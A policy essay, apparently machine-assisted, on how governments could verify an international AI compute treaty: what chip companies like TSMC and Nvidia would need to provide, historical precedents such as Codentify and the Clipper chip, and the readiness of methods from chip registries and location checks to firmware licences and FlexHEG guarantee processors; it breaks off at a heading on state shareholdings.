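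Chip companies should therefore help design inspections early and test them in working factories before governments finalize the text of a treaty. This might not go as well as it did with chemicals, mainly because the chemical companies helped police a product that none of them sold, while a treaty capping computing power would have TSMC and Nvidia help police their best-selling product. Their engineers could use the trials to argue for inspection methods that detect less.

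### Codentify and the tobacco treaty

Tobacco companies went further than helping to design the checks. They tried to supply the checking system themselves.

Smuggled cigarettes avoid tax, so they are cheap and increase sales. Governments accused the big manufacturers of supplying the smugglers. In 2004 Philip Morris International settled with the European Union, agreeing to pay $1.25 billion over twelve years and to track its products more closely, without admitting wrongdoing. It then patented Codentify, a system that prints a code on each pack. Factory machines generate the code from details such as the production line, time and intended market, and encrypt it. An official or a smoker can later enter the code to check it.

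In November 2010 the company licensed Codentify free of charge to its three main competitors, British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International. The four formed the Digital Coding and Tracking Association, which promoted the system to governments. TobaccoTactics' *Track and Trace*, from a University of Bath site that monitors the industry, explains that governments instead needed a mark that let them follow each pack from the factory to the point where all taxes have been paid, and so find where any diverted pack left the legal route.

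A Codentify code shows where a pack began, but officials also need a record of each company that handled it afterwards. The manufacturers also controlled the machines that made the codes, so one that ran a secret shift could have left the codes off or kept them out of the count. The system's promoters had listed such off-the-books production by licensed factories, outside normal hours, among the problems it would address.

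#### Article 8

In 2012 the members of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty adopted a Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which took effect in 2018. Article 8 requires each member to set up a tracking system under its own control. *Status of the tobacco product tracking and tracing system*, by the French anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, quotes the protocol's definition of tracking, which covers monitoring by "competent authorities or any person acting on their behalf". That wording could include tobacco companies, but another clause bars governments from delegating their duties under the article to the industry or letting it perform them. Officials may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary, although they can make it pay the costs of meeting those duties.

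According to TobaccoTactics, the negotiators excluded the industry because of documented evidence that it had been complicit in smuggling. Excluding it in practice has been harder. In 2016 Philip Morris sold Codentify to Inexto, which researchers found kept links to the industry. A government that hired Inexto could say it had not delegated anything to a tobacco company. In the European Union's own system, which began in 2019, independent bodies issue the codes, but each manufacturer pays the firm that stores its data and chooses that firm, subject to the European Commission's approval.

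Tobacco companies had much more to gain from a weak system than chemical companies did, because they also earn money from smuggled packs. Chip companies are somewhere in between. There is no public evidence that any of them organised smuggling, but Applied Materials shipped machines to SMIC without licences, and Nvidia gains from a sale even if the buyer passes the chip on. Article 8 suggests that a chip company might put marks or tracking functions into its products and pay for the system, while somebody else issues the identities, keeps the records and decides what counts as a violation.

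Governments could shut the tobacco companies out because many other firms can print a secure code on a cardboard box. An outside firm cannot add an identity deep inside an Nvidia processor after TSMC has made it, and would need both companies' help to add one earlier. Governments may therefore have to delegate some of the work to the chip companies, but who should hold the keys to such an identity is a separate question.

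### The Clipper chip

The American government faced this dependence in 1993, when it wanted to add a new function to other companies' products. Encryption was becoming cheap enough for ordinary telephones, and the police feared losing the ability to tap them. In April the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let the government decrypt them. Mykotronx designed the chip, and VLSI Technology manufactured it. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the early price as $16 blank and $26 programmed.

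Each chip had its own secret key. The government split each key in two and gave one half to the Commerce Department's standards institute and the other to the Treasury, an arrangement known as key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key to that conversation, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could record the block, read the serial number, collect both halves of the chip's key from the agencies and decrypt the call. A receiving chip would not work unless the block looked valid.

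AT&T agreed to use Clipper in a device it had developed to encrypt telephone calls. The FBI bought about 9,000 of the devices to get the market started. In the public consultation on the technical standard, some 300 letters opposed the plan and two supported it. The government adopted the standard anyway in 1994, but it remained voluntary for private companies.

#### Objections

Blaze recalls the main objections to the Clipper chip in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Criminals had little reason to use encryption that the government had announced it could read. Companies had little reason to buy special chips when software would soon handle encryption. The cipher was a secret National Security Agency design, so outsiders could not tell whether it was sound. Nobody could be sure that the stored keys would stay safe.

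Matt Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had also found a flaw in 1994. The receiving chip tested the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to a chip until one passed. Each attempt took about 0.04 seconds, and the search took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages with a block that was useless to the police. The search was slow for a phone call but quick enough for other uses.

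Foreign sales were the industry's biggest worry, because American agencies held all the keys and a foreign customer such as a German bank would not want its calls to depend on them. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption without escrow. By the mid-1990s experts expected these limits to cost American companies billions of dollars, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that many businesses liked the idea of a spare key for emergencies but objected to the government having any say over who held it.

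The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, suggested in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the government try escrow for its own purposes first, and advised against promoting escrow aggressively until the government had more experience with it.

#### Other governments

The administration tried several successors. In 1996 it proposed to let approved private organisations hold the keys, and called for international agreements on sharing them. Opponents named this plan "Clipper III" and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), complained that it would make escrow a condition of taking part in the new global networks. Later that year the government offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for up to two years if they promised to develop ones that supported escrow, according to a timeline on the website of W3C, the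 web standards body.

Washington also sent an ambassador, David Aaron, to win over other countries, and sought support through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's March 1997 guidelines permitted but did not require national policies to allow lawful access to keys, and most members ignored the idea. Without foreign partners, escrow would have put American products at a disadvantage abroad, and criminals could have bought foreign ones instead. By early 2000 the United States had lifted most of its limits on encryption exports.

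*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations that scholars have offered for the failure: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, legal challenges to the export rules, conflict with Congress, and companies' fears for their foreign sales. Congress and the courts probably explain why the government gave up on the later plans. Clipper itself had already failed by then, because it was voluntary and hardly anybody wanted it. Electronics companies had a veto over it only collectively, because each could decline to build it in and lose nothing.

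Clipper suggests that a verification function in a chip needs a published design that hostile experts have tried to break, and that no one government should be able to operate it alone. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, went further in 2025, citing Clipper as a reason not to build remote controls into chips at all, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

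Clipper's failure may be a poor guide to demand, though, because its customers could install encryption software without a back door instead. Advanced AI processors have no software substitute, so if every leading designer had to include the same function, buyers outside China would have few alternatives. Chinese buyers could turn to Huawei, and their government's complaints about an alleged back door in the H20 showed the kind of suspicion that foreign customers felt towards Clipper.

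## What would each verification method need from the companies?

Electronics companies defeated the Clipper chip by not using it. Chip companies would have more influence over an AI agreement, because several methods of verifying one would start from TSMC's records or run inside Nvidia's processors. Other methods would use power meters or inspectors in data centres and would need much less from either company.

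*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have at least a working prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to one. Ansari took the ratings from published work and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed.

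The ratings, like the July 2026 taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten, leave out commercial and legal obstacles, so a method could be ready to use and still fail because one company won't cooperate.

### Counting chips as they are made

The simplest method uses records that companies already keep. The foundry declares how many wafers it started and how many dies worked. The packager declares how many dies it received and how many finished chips it shipped, and the three HBM makers declare how many memory stacks they sold and to whom. Each finished chip then gets an entry in a registry, and its owners report every sale or move until the chip is scrapped.

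Inspectors would not have to trust any one company, because they could check its figures against those of other companies. The imaginary foundry in the comparison with uranium plants misreported its yield and kept 9,000 AI dies a month. To turn those dies into chips like Nvidia's H200, which carries six memory stacks, someone would need 54,000 stacks beyond those used in declared chips. The foundry's declared output of 411,000 dies would use about 2.5 million stacks, so the discrepancy would be about 2%. Packaging also ruins some stacks, and inspectors would need an accurate count of those to notice a discrepancy that small.

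TSMC packages most of the AI chips it makes, so it could misreport both its die and package counts. The memory makers' figures would then be the main independent check. If a memory maker refused to provide them, inspectors could use the packager's delivery records, although those come from the company they are trying to check. If TSMC refused, nobody else could supply the starting count. Ansari rates customs data analysis as currently deployable, but the analysis gives only estimates.

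Taiwan's government could probably obtain TSMC's records easily by ordering the company to hand them over, much as the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's. Making sure the records were complete would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to halt production, but doing so at TSMC would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, so governments would probably tolerate some gaps in the company's records before going that far.

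Factory counts also miss the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Sales records from Nvidia and the server builders could trace many of these chips, at least to their first buyers.

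### Location verification

A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification checks whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in the same city. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and light would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hainan. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves little, because network congestion could also cause the delay. The system therefore needs servers close to where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen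 servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It still prefers timed signals to alternatives such as video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in. Inspectors would follow up suspicious results in person, since a chip that doesn't respond might be in China, in a warehouse or broken. The checks would therefore mostly give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

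Location checks need the cooperation of the chip's designer above all. Nvidia's H100 accepts only firmware, its built-in control software, that carries a valid signature, so outsiders can't add a location check without Nvidia's help. Nvidia would also have to confirm which key belongs to which chip. If it refused, the method would cover only other designers' chips. If it vouched for a key that wasn't inside a chip, the server checking the location would get convincing replies from the wrong place. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even as it changes hands.

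### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been debating location checks since May 2025, when eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would have required chipmakers to build location checks into advanced AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, supported the bill. He told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Around the same time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

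The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips that shows whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. The department could therefore accept audits and never require location checks in the chips.

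Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, giving an owner time to move chips before the auditors came. The objection is fair, and the uranium inspectors insisted on unannounced access for the same reason. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the rules applied. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The group points to working prototypes on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location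 checks are "technically feasible to develop".

Foster went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

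Foster cosponsored the bill and is the only source for these conversations, but his account fits Nvidia's own statement about software. The association might not strictly have contradicted it, since a company can know how to build a location check and still doubt that it can have one working on every exported chip within a year. But Nvidia has a seat on the association's board and could have asked it to explain which part was infeasible. The dispute resembles the case in the worked example where a company overstates the cost of a rule, which only its own engineers can estimate well, though here Congress happened to have a member who knew enough about chips to ask.

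#### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. Using it was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said that "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out its chips, would have to use it if they were outside the United States. House members questioned Huang behind closed doors the next day. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department uses the software's records in audits, and that Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

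The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 processors, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Huang, who had previously denied the problem, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

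Nvidia has offered officials Fleet Intelligence, a system that it runs itself, as the tobacco companies did with Codentify. Nvidia decides who must use it and could relax the requirement once Congress loses interest. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal duty, but in early December it was still being negotiated as part of the defence bill.

### Remote attestation

Inspectors verifying an AI treaty would need to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is. Remote attestation might let them check the chip's activity without seeing the owner's data. Nvidia already sells remote attestation to cloud customers who don't want the data centre's operator to read their work.

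When an H100 starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then produce a signed report of its identity and the software it is running. The report's signature depends on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. These keys are part of the chip's root of trust, the keys and circuits that all its other security checks rely on. A verifier checks the signature and compares the reported software with a list of approved versions.

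Under a treaty, a developer could use attestation to show that it had run a certain safety test, or that a training run had stayed under a compute limit. Ansari says chips can't do this well enough yet. The H100's protected mode works for jobs on one processor, but the largest training runs use many thousands. Nvidia has indicated that later generations will protect work spread over several processors. Past versions of the technology on other companies' chips have also repeatedly had security flaws.

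Attestation relies on the designer's honesty more than any other method does. Nvidia supplies the keys, the firmware and the list of approved software, so if it approved software that reported falsely, the verifier would still see a valid signature. Google would be vouching for itself, because it designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres. Nvidia seems less likely to refuse attestation than other functions, because its customers already want it. But those customers want protection from the data centre's operator, while a treaty would have to guard against the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart.

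### Licences enforced by firmware

Attestation reports on a chip's activity, whereas a licence could limit it. In a scheme called offline licensing, the chip needs a signed file that allows a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, the firmware cuts it to 1% of its normal performance until the owner loads a new file, which the owner can do without connecting the chip to the internet. Intel has sold a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features on its processors for customers who pay.

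The H100 already counts the operations it performs, so Nvidia could adapt those counters to measure use against a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters were built to find faults. A stronger design would scatter thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which would disable a piece of essential circuitry without a valid licence. Designers would have to include the locks from the start. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

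Nvidia would write the firmware and stop owners from reinstalling older versions, while a regulator issued the licences. If Nvidia refused, the regulator could not impose the limit on chips that accept only Nvidia-signed firmware. It could still ban Nvidia from selling chips without the licensing function, but that would be an expensive way to make Nvidia comply.

Nvidia opposes this kind of control much more firmly than it opposes tracking. David Reber's August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, argued that a hidden control in a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He accepted software that customers choose to install and can control. Fleet Intelligence fit that description while it was optional, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds.

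Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and officials would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Nvidia's objection has some force, because a licensing system lets whoever issues the licences slow down data centres in other countries, and its failure could disrupt honest users. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative for political reasons, because many states would refuse to depend on one government's permission. One proposed remedy is to require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

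### A guarantee processor beside the chip

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would put these functions in a small, separate guarantee processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could count computations, record which data a training run used, and check a licence. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

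This design could reduce the need to trust Nvidia. Its proposers recommend publishing the design of the guarantee processor so that experts from any country could examine it, as critics of the Clipper chip wanted. Governments could also later change the rules the processor enforces without waiting for a new chip.

FlexHEG would need more work from the companies than any other method. Nvidia would have to explain how its chip exchanges data and leave room for an extra processor, and a packager would have to fit both into the enclosure. Nobody has published figures for how much the processor would slow the chip down. The proposers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari puts FlexHEG in the "requires R&D" category.

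If Nvidia refused, a government could pay another company to attach the enclosure to finished chips, but that company would have to work out the connections itself. A chip company that cooperated reluctantly might be a bigger problem, since it could deliver a processor that met the specification but slowed the chip so much that customers demanded an exemption.

### Measuring power and network traffic

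Inspectors can measure signs of chips' activity from outside the chips. Training a large model draws steady, high power for weeks, and the processors constantly exchange data over fast networks. Inspectors could install their own meters on power lines and network cables. These meters would also work with old chips that have no security features.

Power use alone is a crude signal of AI training. Training the 2022 language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and weather simulations on the same kind of hardware can draw as much. Combining power with network and processor data works better. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though only where nobody was trying to hide the training.

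Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. If inspectors checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were undeclared training runs, a test that misclassified 5% of each group would flag 95 of the undeclared runs and 495 legitimate jobs. Network traffic is also becoming a less reliable clue because developers are learning to train models over ordinary internet connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way.

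This method requires cooperation from data centre operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon and the neoclouds, which already hold much of the data because they use it for billing. Nvidia could help by publishing how its chips behave under different workloads, but inspectors could also buy some chips and measure them, so a refusal by Nvidia would cause a delay at most. Inspectors would easily notice if an operator refused them access to its building, whereas a foundry could quietly leave wafers out of its records.

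### Inspectors and re-running declared work

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, four include verification functions in chips, and three include licences enforced by firmware. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and look for tampering, and Ansari rates inspection as deployable today. Its main drawback is the number of trained people it needs, which grows with the number of sites.

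Some proposals would have inspectors repeat part of a chip's past work, because they can't tell what it computed by looking at it. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation from the snapshot at the start of each one using the same data, and checks that the result matches the next snapshot closely enough.

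Checking saved work by repeating some of it needn't take much computing power. Suppose a developer saved 10,000 intervals and falsified 5% of them. An inspector who repeated 60 random ones, or 0.6% of the work, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that didn't match. The larger gap is work that the developer never recorded. To find that, inspectors have to account for all of a chip's time, using either its power use or records kept by the chip itself.

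To prove how it trained a model, the developer would have to hand over model snapshots and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. One proposal is to check the training on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. Nvidia or another chip designer would have to supply that cluster, and would also have to write the firmware if the chip itself kept the logs. Ansari rates this kind of proof of training as requiring R&D, because nobody has yet built a protocol that is both secure and efficient enough.

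The table summarises what each method needs, with Ansari's ratings.

| Method | Who must cooperate | What they must provide | Effect of refusal or false reports | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | TSMC, other packagers, three HBM makers | Wafer, yield, packaging and memory records | New chips can go missing; the companies' figures partly check each other | Near-term for a registry; currently deployable for customs data |
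| Location verification | Nvidia and other designers; chip owners | Signed firmware, key lists, intended locations | Covers only cooperating designers; false keys give false locations | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware |
| Remote attestation | Designers | Keys, firmware and a list of approved software | False reports look genuine | Near-term on existing features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
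| Firmware licences | Designers | Firmware that enforces the limit | Chips run without limits | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Designers and packagers | Interfaces, space and assembly | No version that works at full speed | Requires R&D |
| Power and network measurement | Data centre operators | Access for meters | Inspectors notice a refusal; disguised work may pass | Currently deployable for coarse checks; near-term to identify AI work reliably |
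| Inspection | Data centre operators | Access to buildings and chips | Inspectors notice a refusal | Currently deployable |
| Re-running declared work | AI developers; designers for the chip's own logs | Snapshots, data and logs | Unrecorded work escapes | Requires R&D |

Most of the verification methods that require the least from Nvidia are ready to use. They show where chips are and roughly how busy they are. Most methods that could prove what a chip computed, or stop it from running, require new work from the chip's designer.

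### When would new chips make a difference?

A function built into new chips would not cover chips already in use, so an agreement that relied on it would have to wait until enough new chips were in use. How long this takes depends on how quickly the world's stock of AI chips grows.

Suppose the stock of chips doubles every 10 months, which recent growth makes plausible, and nobody retires any chips. If every chip made after a launch date has the new function, those chips make up 1 − 2^(−*t*/10) of the stock *t* months after that date. Their share is 50% after 10 months, 75% after 20 and 90% after about 33.

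Ansari cites a published estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the chips would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. The table starts from today's 20.2 million chips and applies the growth assumption to both ends of the development range.

| | 18 months of development | 4 years of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without the function at launch | 70 million | 560 million |
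| New chips reach 50% of the stock | Month 28 | Month 58 |
| New chips reach 75% of the stock | Month 38 | Month 68 |
| New chips reach 90% of the stock | Month 51 | Month 81 |
| End of the published estimate | Month 66 | Month 96 |

The published allowance of four years for the new chips to spread is cautious by this measure, since they would make up 96% of the stock by then. The launch date makes the biggest difference. Slow development delays every milestone by 30 months, which is longer than new chips need to reach three quarters of the stock, and leaves eight times as many chips without the function. The stock is unlikely to keep doubling at this rate for four years, and slower growth would slow the spread of new chips. If the stock doubled every 20 months, new chips would need 40 months after launch to reach 75% of it.

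A treaty that limits chip production could delay on-chip verification. If it froze production at the rate of the launch month, chips with the new function would still make up 50% of the total after about 14 months, but would take about 43 months to reach 75%. If it stopped production, no such chips would appear. Drafters who want both a cap and on-chip verification would have to provide for replacing old chips with new ones, which would benefit Nvidia.

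A firmware update avoids most of this delay when existing chips can run it. Nvidia could send a location check to H100s already in data centres, so the wait would depend on how quickly it wrote the update and whether owners installed it. The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline looks reasonable for such an update but very short for new circuits.

Nvidia's customers expect a new generation of chips about every year, and engineers settle each generation's main features long before it ships. A designer could agree to add a verification function and then delay it by one generation for technical reasons that few outsiders could judge. At the assumed growth rate, that one-year delay would multiply the number of chips without the function by 2.3.

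## Could verification work without the companies, or against their wishes?

A verification function would be useless, even if Nvidia delivered it on time, unless governments believed its reports. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to accept evidence from chips that the other side's companies had designed or made, and both governments can legally give companies secret orders. Engineers have proposed designs that require less trust in any one company, but most still need help from Nvidia, TSMC or both. Governments would have to secure that help while the companies' products remain hard to replace.

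### Why each side would doubt the other's chips

On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington had promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were "mature", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It mentioned "serious security issues" but named no specific flaw, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

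Nvidia denied that the H20 had a back door. Beijing also wanted Chinese developers to buy from Huawei, so the regulator's summons is poor evidence of one. But American policy has since moved towards the controls the regulator described. Nvidia makes some foreign cloud companies run software that estimates where their chips are, and Representative Foster wants advanced processors to work only with a licence.

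Under a treaty, China would also worry that American chips might under-report training runs. Attestation relies on Nvidia's list of approved software, so Washington could order Nvidia to approve software that did this, and outsiders might never notice. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips. A state can't realistically open and alter thousands of processors one by one, but a flaw added during design, manufacture or packaging would affect a whole production run.

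The United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei processor made by SMIC. Both companies are on the Entity List, and in 2022 American regulators stopped approving new Huawei telecoms equipment because they feared spying. The US government is therefore unlikely to accept Huawei's signature as proof of what Chinese data centres are doing.

Examining a rival's design might not settle whether it is secure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Experts could study both in full and still disagree about them. Aarne and Petrie expect physical protections to be harder to judge than encryption because the science is less developed.

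### Designs that need less trust

One remedy is to publish the design of a chip's root of trust, as the open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra do, so that experts from any country can look for flaws. Scher and Thiergart warn that open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips, but speed matters much less for a root of trust because it does little computing. The larger drawback is that a published design doesn't prove the factory followed it. Very suspicious governments might also reject any existing design and insist on a new one. Developing it could take years, with their engineers justifying each choice to one another.

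#### Inspecting production and duplicating parts

Aarne and Petrie propose addressing the factory problem through joint oversight of the plants that make FlexHEG's guarantee processors. Staff from each major bloc would be present at all times, and some machines could not print any other design without an international official's approval. Buyers would receive randomly chosen devices, so nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. Inspectors would also test about one device in 1,000 in detail, including by imaging its circuits.

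If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be 95% for 3,000 altered devices and about 10% for 100. The sample would therefore guard fairly well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but it would do little to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, which might take only one compromised device.

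A foundry would have to admit staff from rival states. TSMC would probably refuse to let them near its most advanced lines, but they might not need that access, because a guarantee processor is simple compared with an AI chip and an older factory could probably make it.

If joint production proved impossible, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. China could then trust the device without trusting the American processor. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the second processor raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. The blocs would still have to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps with one tamper-proof enclosure inside another. An accidental fault in either processor could also stop the chip.

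#### Checks outside the chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, describes a design called Interlock that puts the security functions in devices around the AI chip. With this design, the checks would not require trusting Nvidia or the inside of its chip, but engineers would still need to know how the chip exchanges data.

Every check has weaknesses, so governments could also combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification. In a shared data centre for re-running work, both sides would need confidence that none of the many suppliers, from Nvidia to the memory maker Micron, had planted a flaw. Scher and Thiergart think several layers of ordinary security might be enough there, even if the AI chips themselves were insecure.

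#### Splitting the keys

Whoever can update a guarantee processor's software can change its rules. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, a device would accept an update only if all of a small group of major states had signed it, so no state could add a kill switch alone. Each of these states would be a veto player in Tsebelis's strict sense, since the chip would enforce the unanimity rule.

Unanimity would make all rules harder to introduce, including good ones, and the rules could be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant signatory would accept. Updates would also need to expire, perhaps after three months, so that no state could keep using old rules. Any signatory could then threaten to refuse to sign the next update, which would cause every chip to lock.

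Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules while the signatories argue. But with only three signatories, any two can refuse the extension and make demands of the third.

They also consider replacing unanimity with a large majority vote, and suggest that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes. A vote would give a chokepoint firm a formal say in the rules, whereas until now it has relied on lobbying or on governments needing its help.

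### How could governments secure the companies' help?

#### Licence conditions

Governments can require a built-in check before they let a company sell. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes export rules that require location checks, and circuits that wipe or disable a chip when someone tampers with it. The best precedent is Marconi's company, which agreed in 1904 to exchange messages with its rivals to get a British licence. The threat of a law can work too. The day before House members questioned Huang, Nvidia made its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds and, according to Stanciuc, created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board.

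However, Marconi's operators already knew how to answer a rival's message, while Nvidia's engineers would have to develop something new, so officials would struggle to tell whether a delay was necessary. The rules may also be loose. Newsroom America notes that the Chip Security Act as drafted would accept a company's own attestations as a way of tracking chips.

Export licences also don't cover the chips that Nvidia sells to American data centres. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A treaty that limited American developers would therefore need a domestic law, but the bills now before Congress deal mainly with China.

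#### Wider markets

Governments could instead offer companies more customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that secure, verifiable chips could go to countries that exporters now consider too risky. Nvidia has already accepted conditions in return for access, agreeing to laboratory tests, a volume limit and a 25% payment to sell the H200 in China. Huang estimates that the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, about a tenth of Nvidia's current annual sales.

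Gomes gives another reason to offer a legal route, arguing that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards channels nobody monitors. The argument is mainly about AI models that anyone can download, but it draws partly on chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia processors in 2024 and 2025.

Chip designers also have reason to prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones. They could design a single version, their competitors would bear the same cost, and customers could not avoid verification by changing supplier. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs partly for this reason. Chinese regulators would also find it harder to call the standard an American back door if Beijing had helped write it. This argument is based on incentives, though, and Nvidia has mostly lobbied for fewer conditions rather than shared ones.

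The buyer's government can spoil such a bargain, as Beijing did when it restricted purchases of the H200. The seller's government may also fail to keep it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". A company that spent four years developing a check would want access for much longer than that, but the AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months. If the check failed after the sales, the buyer would still have the chips.

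#### Public money

Governments could pay for the development work or promise to buy the first products. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends requiring tamper protection in chips for high-security government systems and adding this requirement to FedRAMP, the American security standard for cloud services. No suitable standard for AI chips exists, so someone would have to write one first.

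Government purchases have created a rival to a dominant company before. Government contracts supplied most of Telefunken's early revenue and helped it compete with Marconi. But the FBI's order for about 9,000 Clipper devices did not create a market, because few other customers wanted them.

Governments would struggle to matter as much to Nvidia as they did to Telefunken. A check that added 5% to the price of everything Nvidia sells would cost about $23 billion a year at the company's latest quarterly revenue. Paying independent engineers to design and test an open guarantee processor would be far cheaper. It would also give officials their own estimate of what the work costs, making it harder for a company to exaggerate.

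#### State shareholdings

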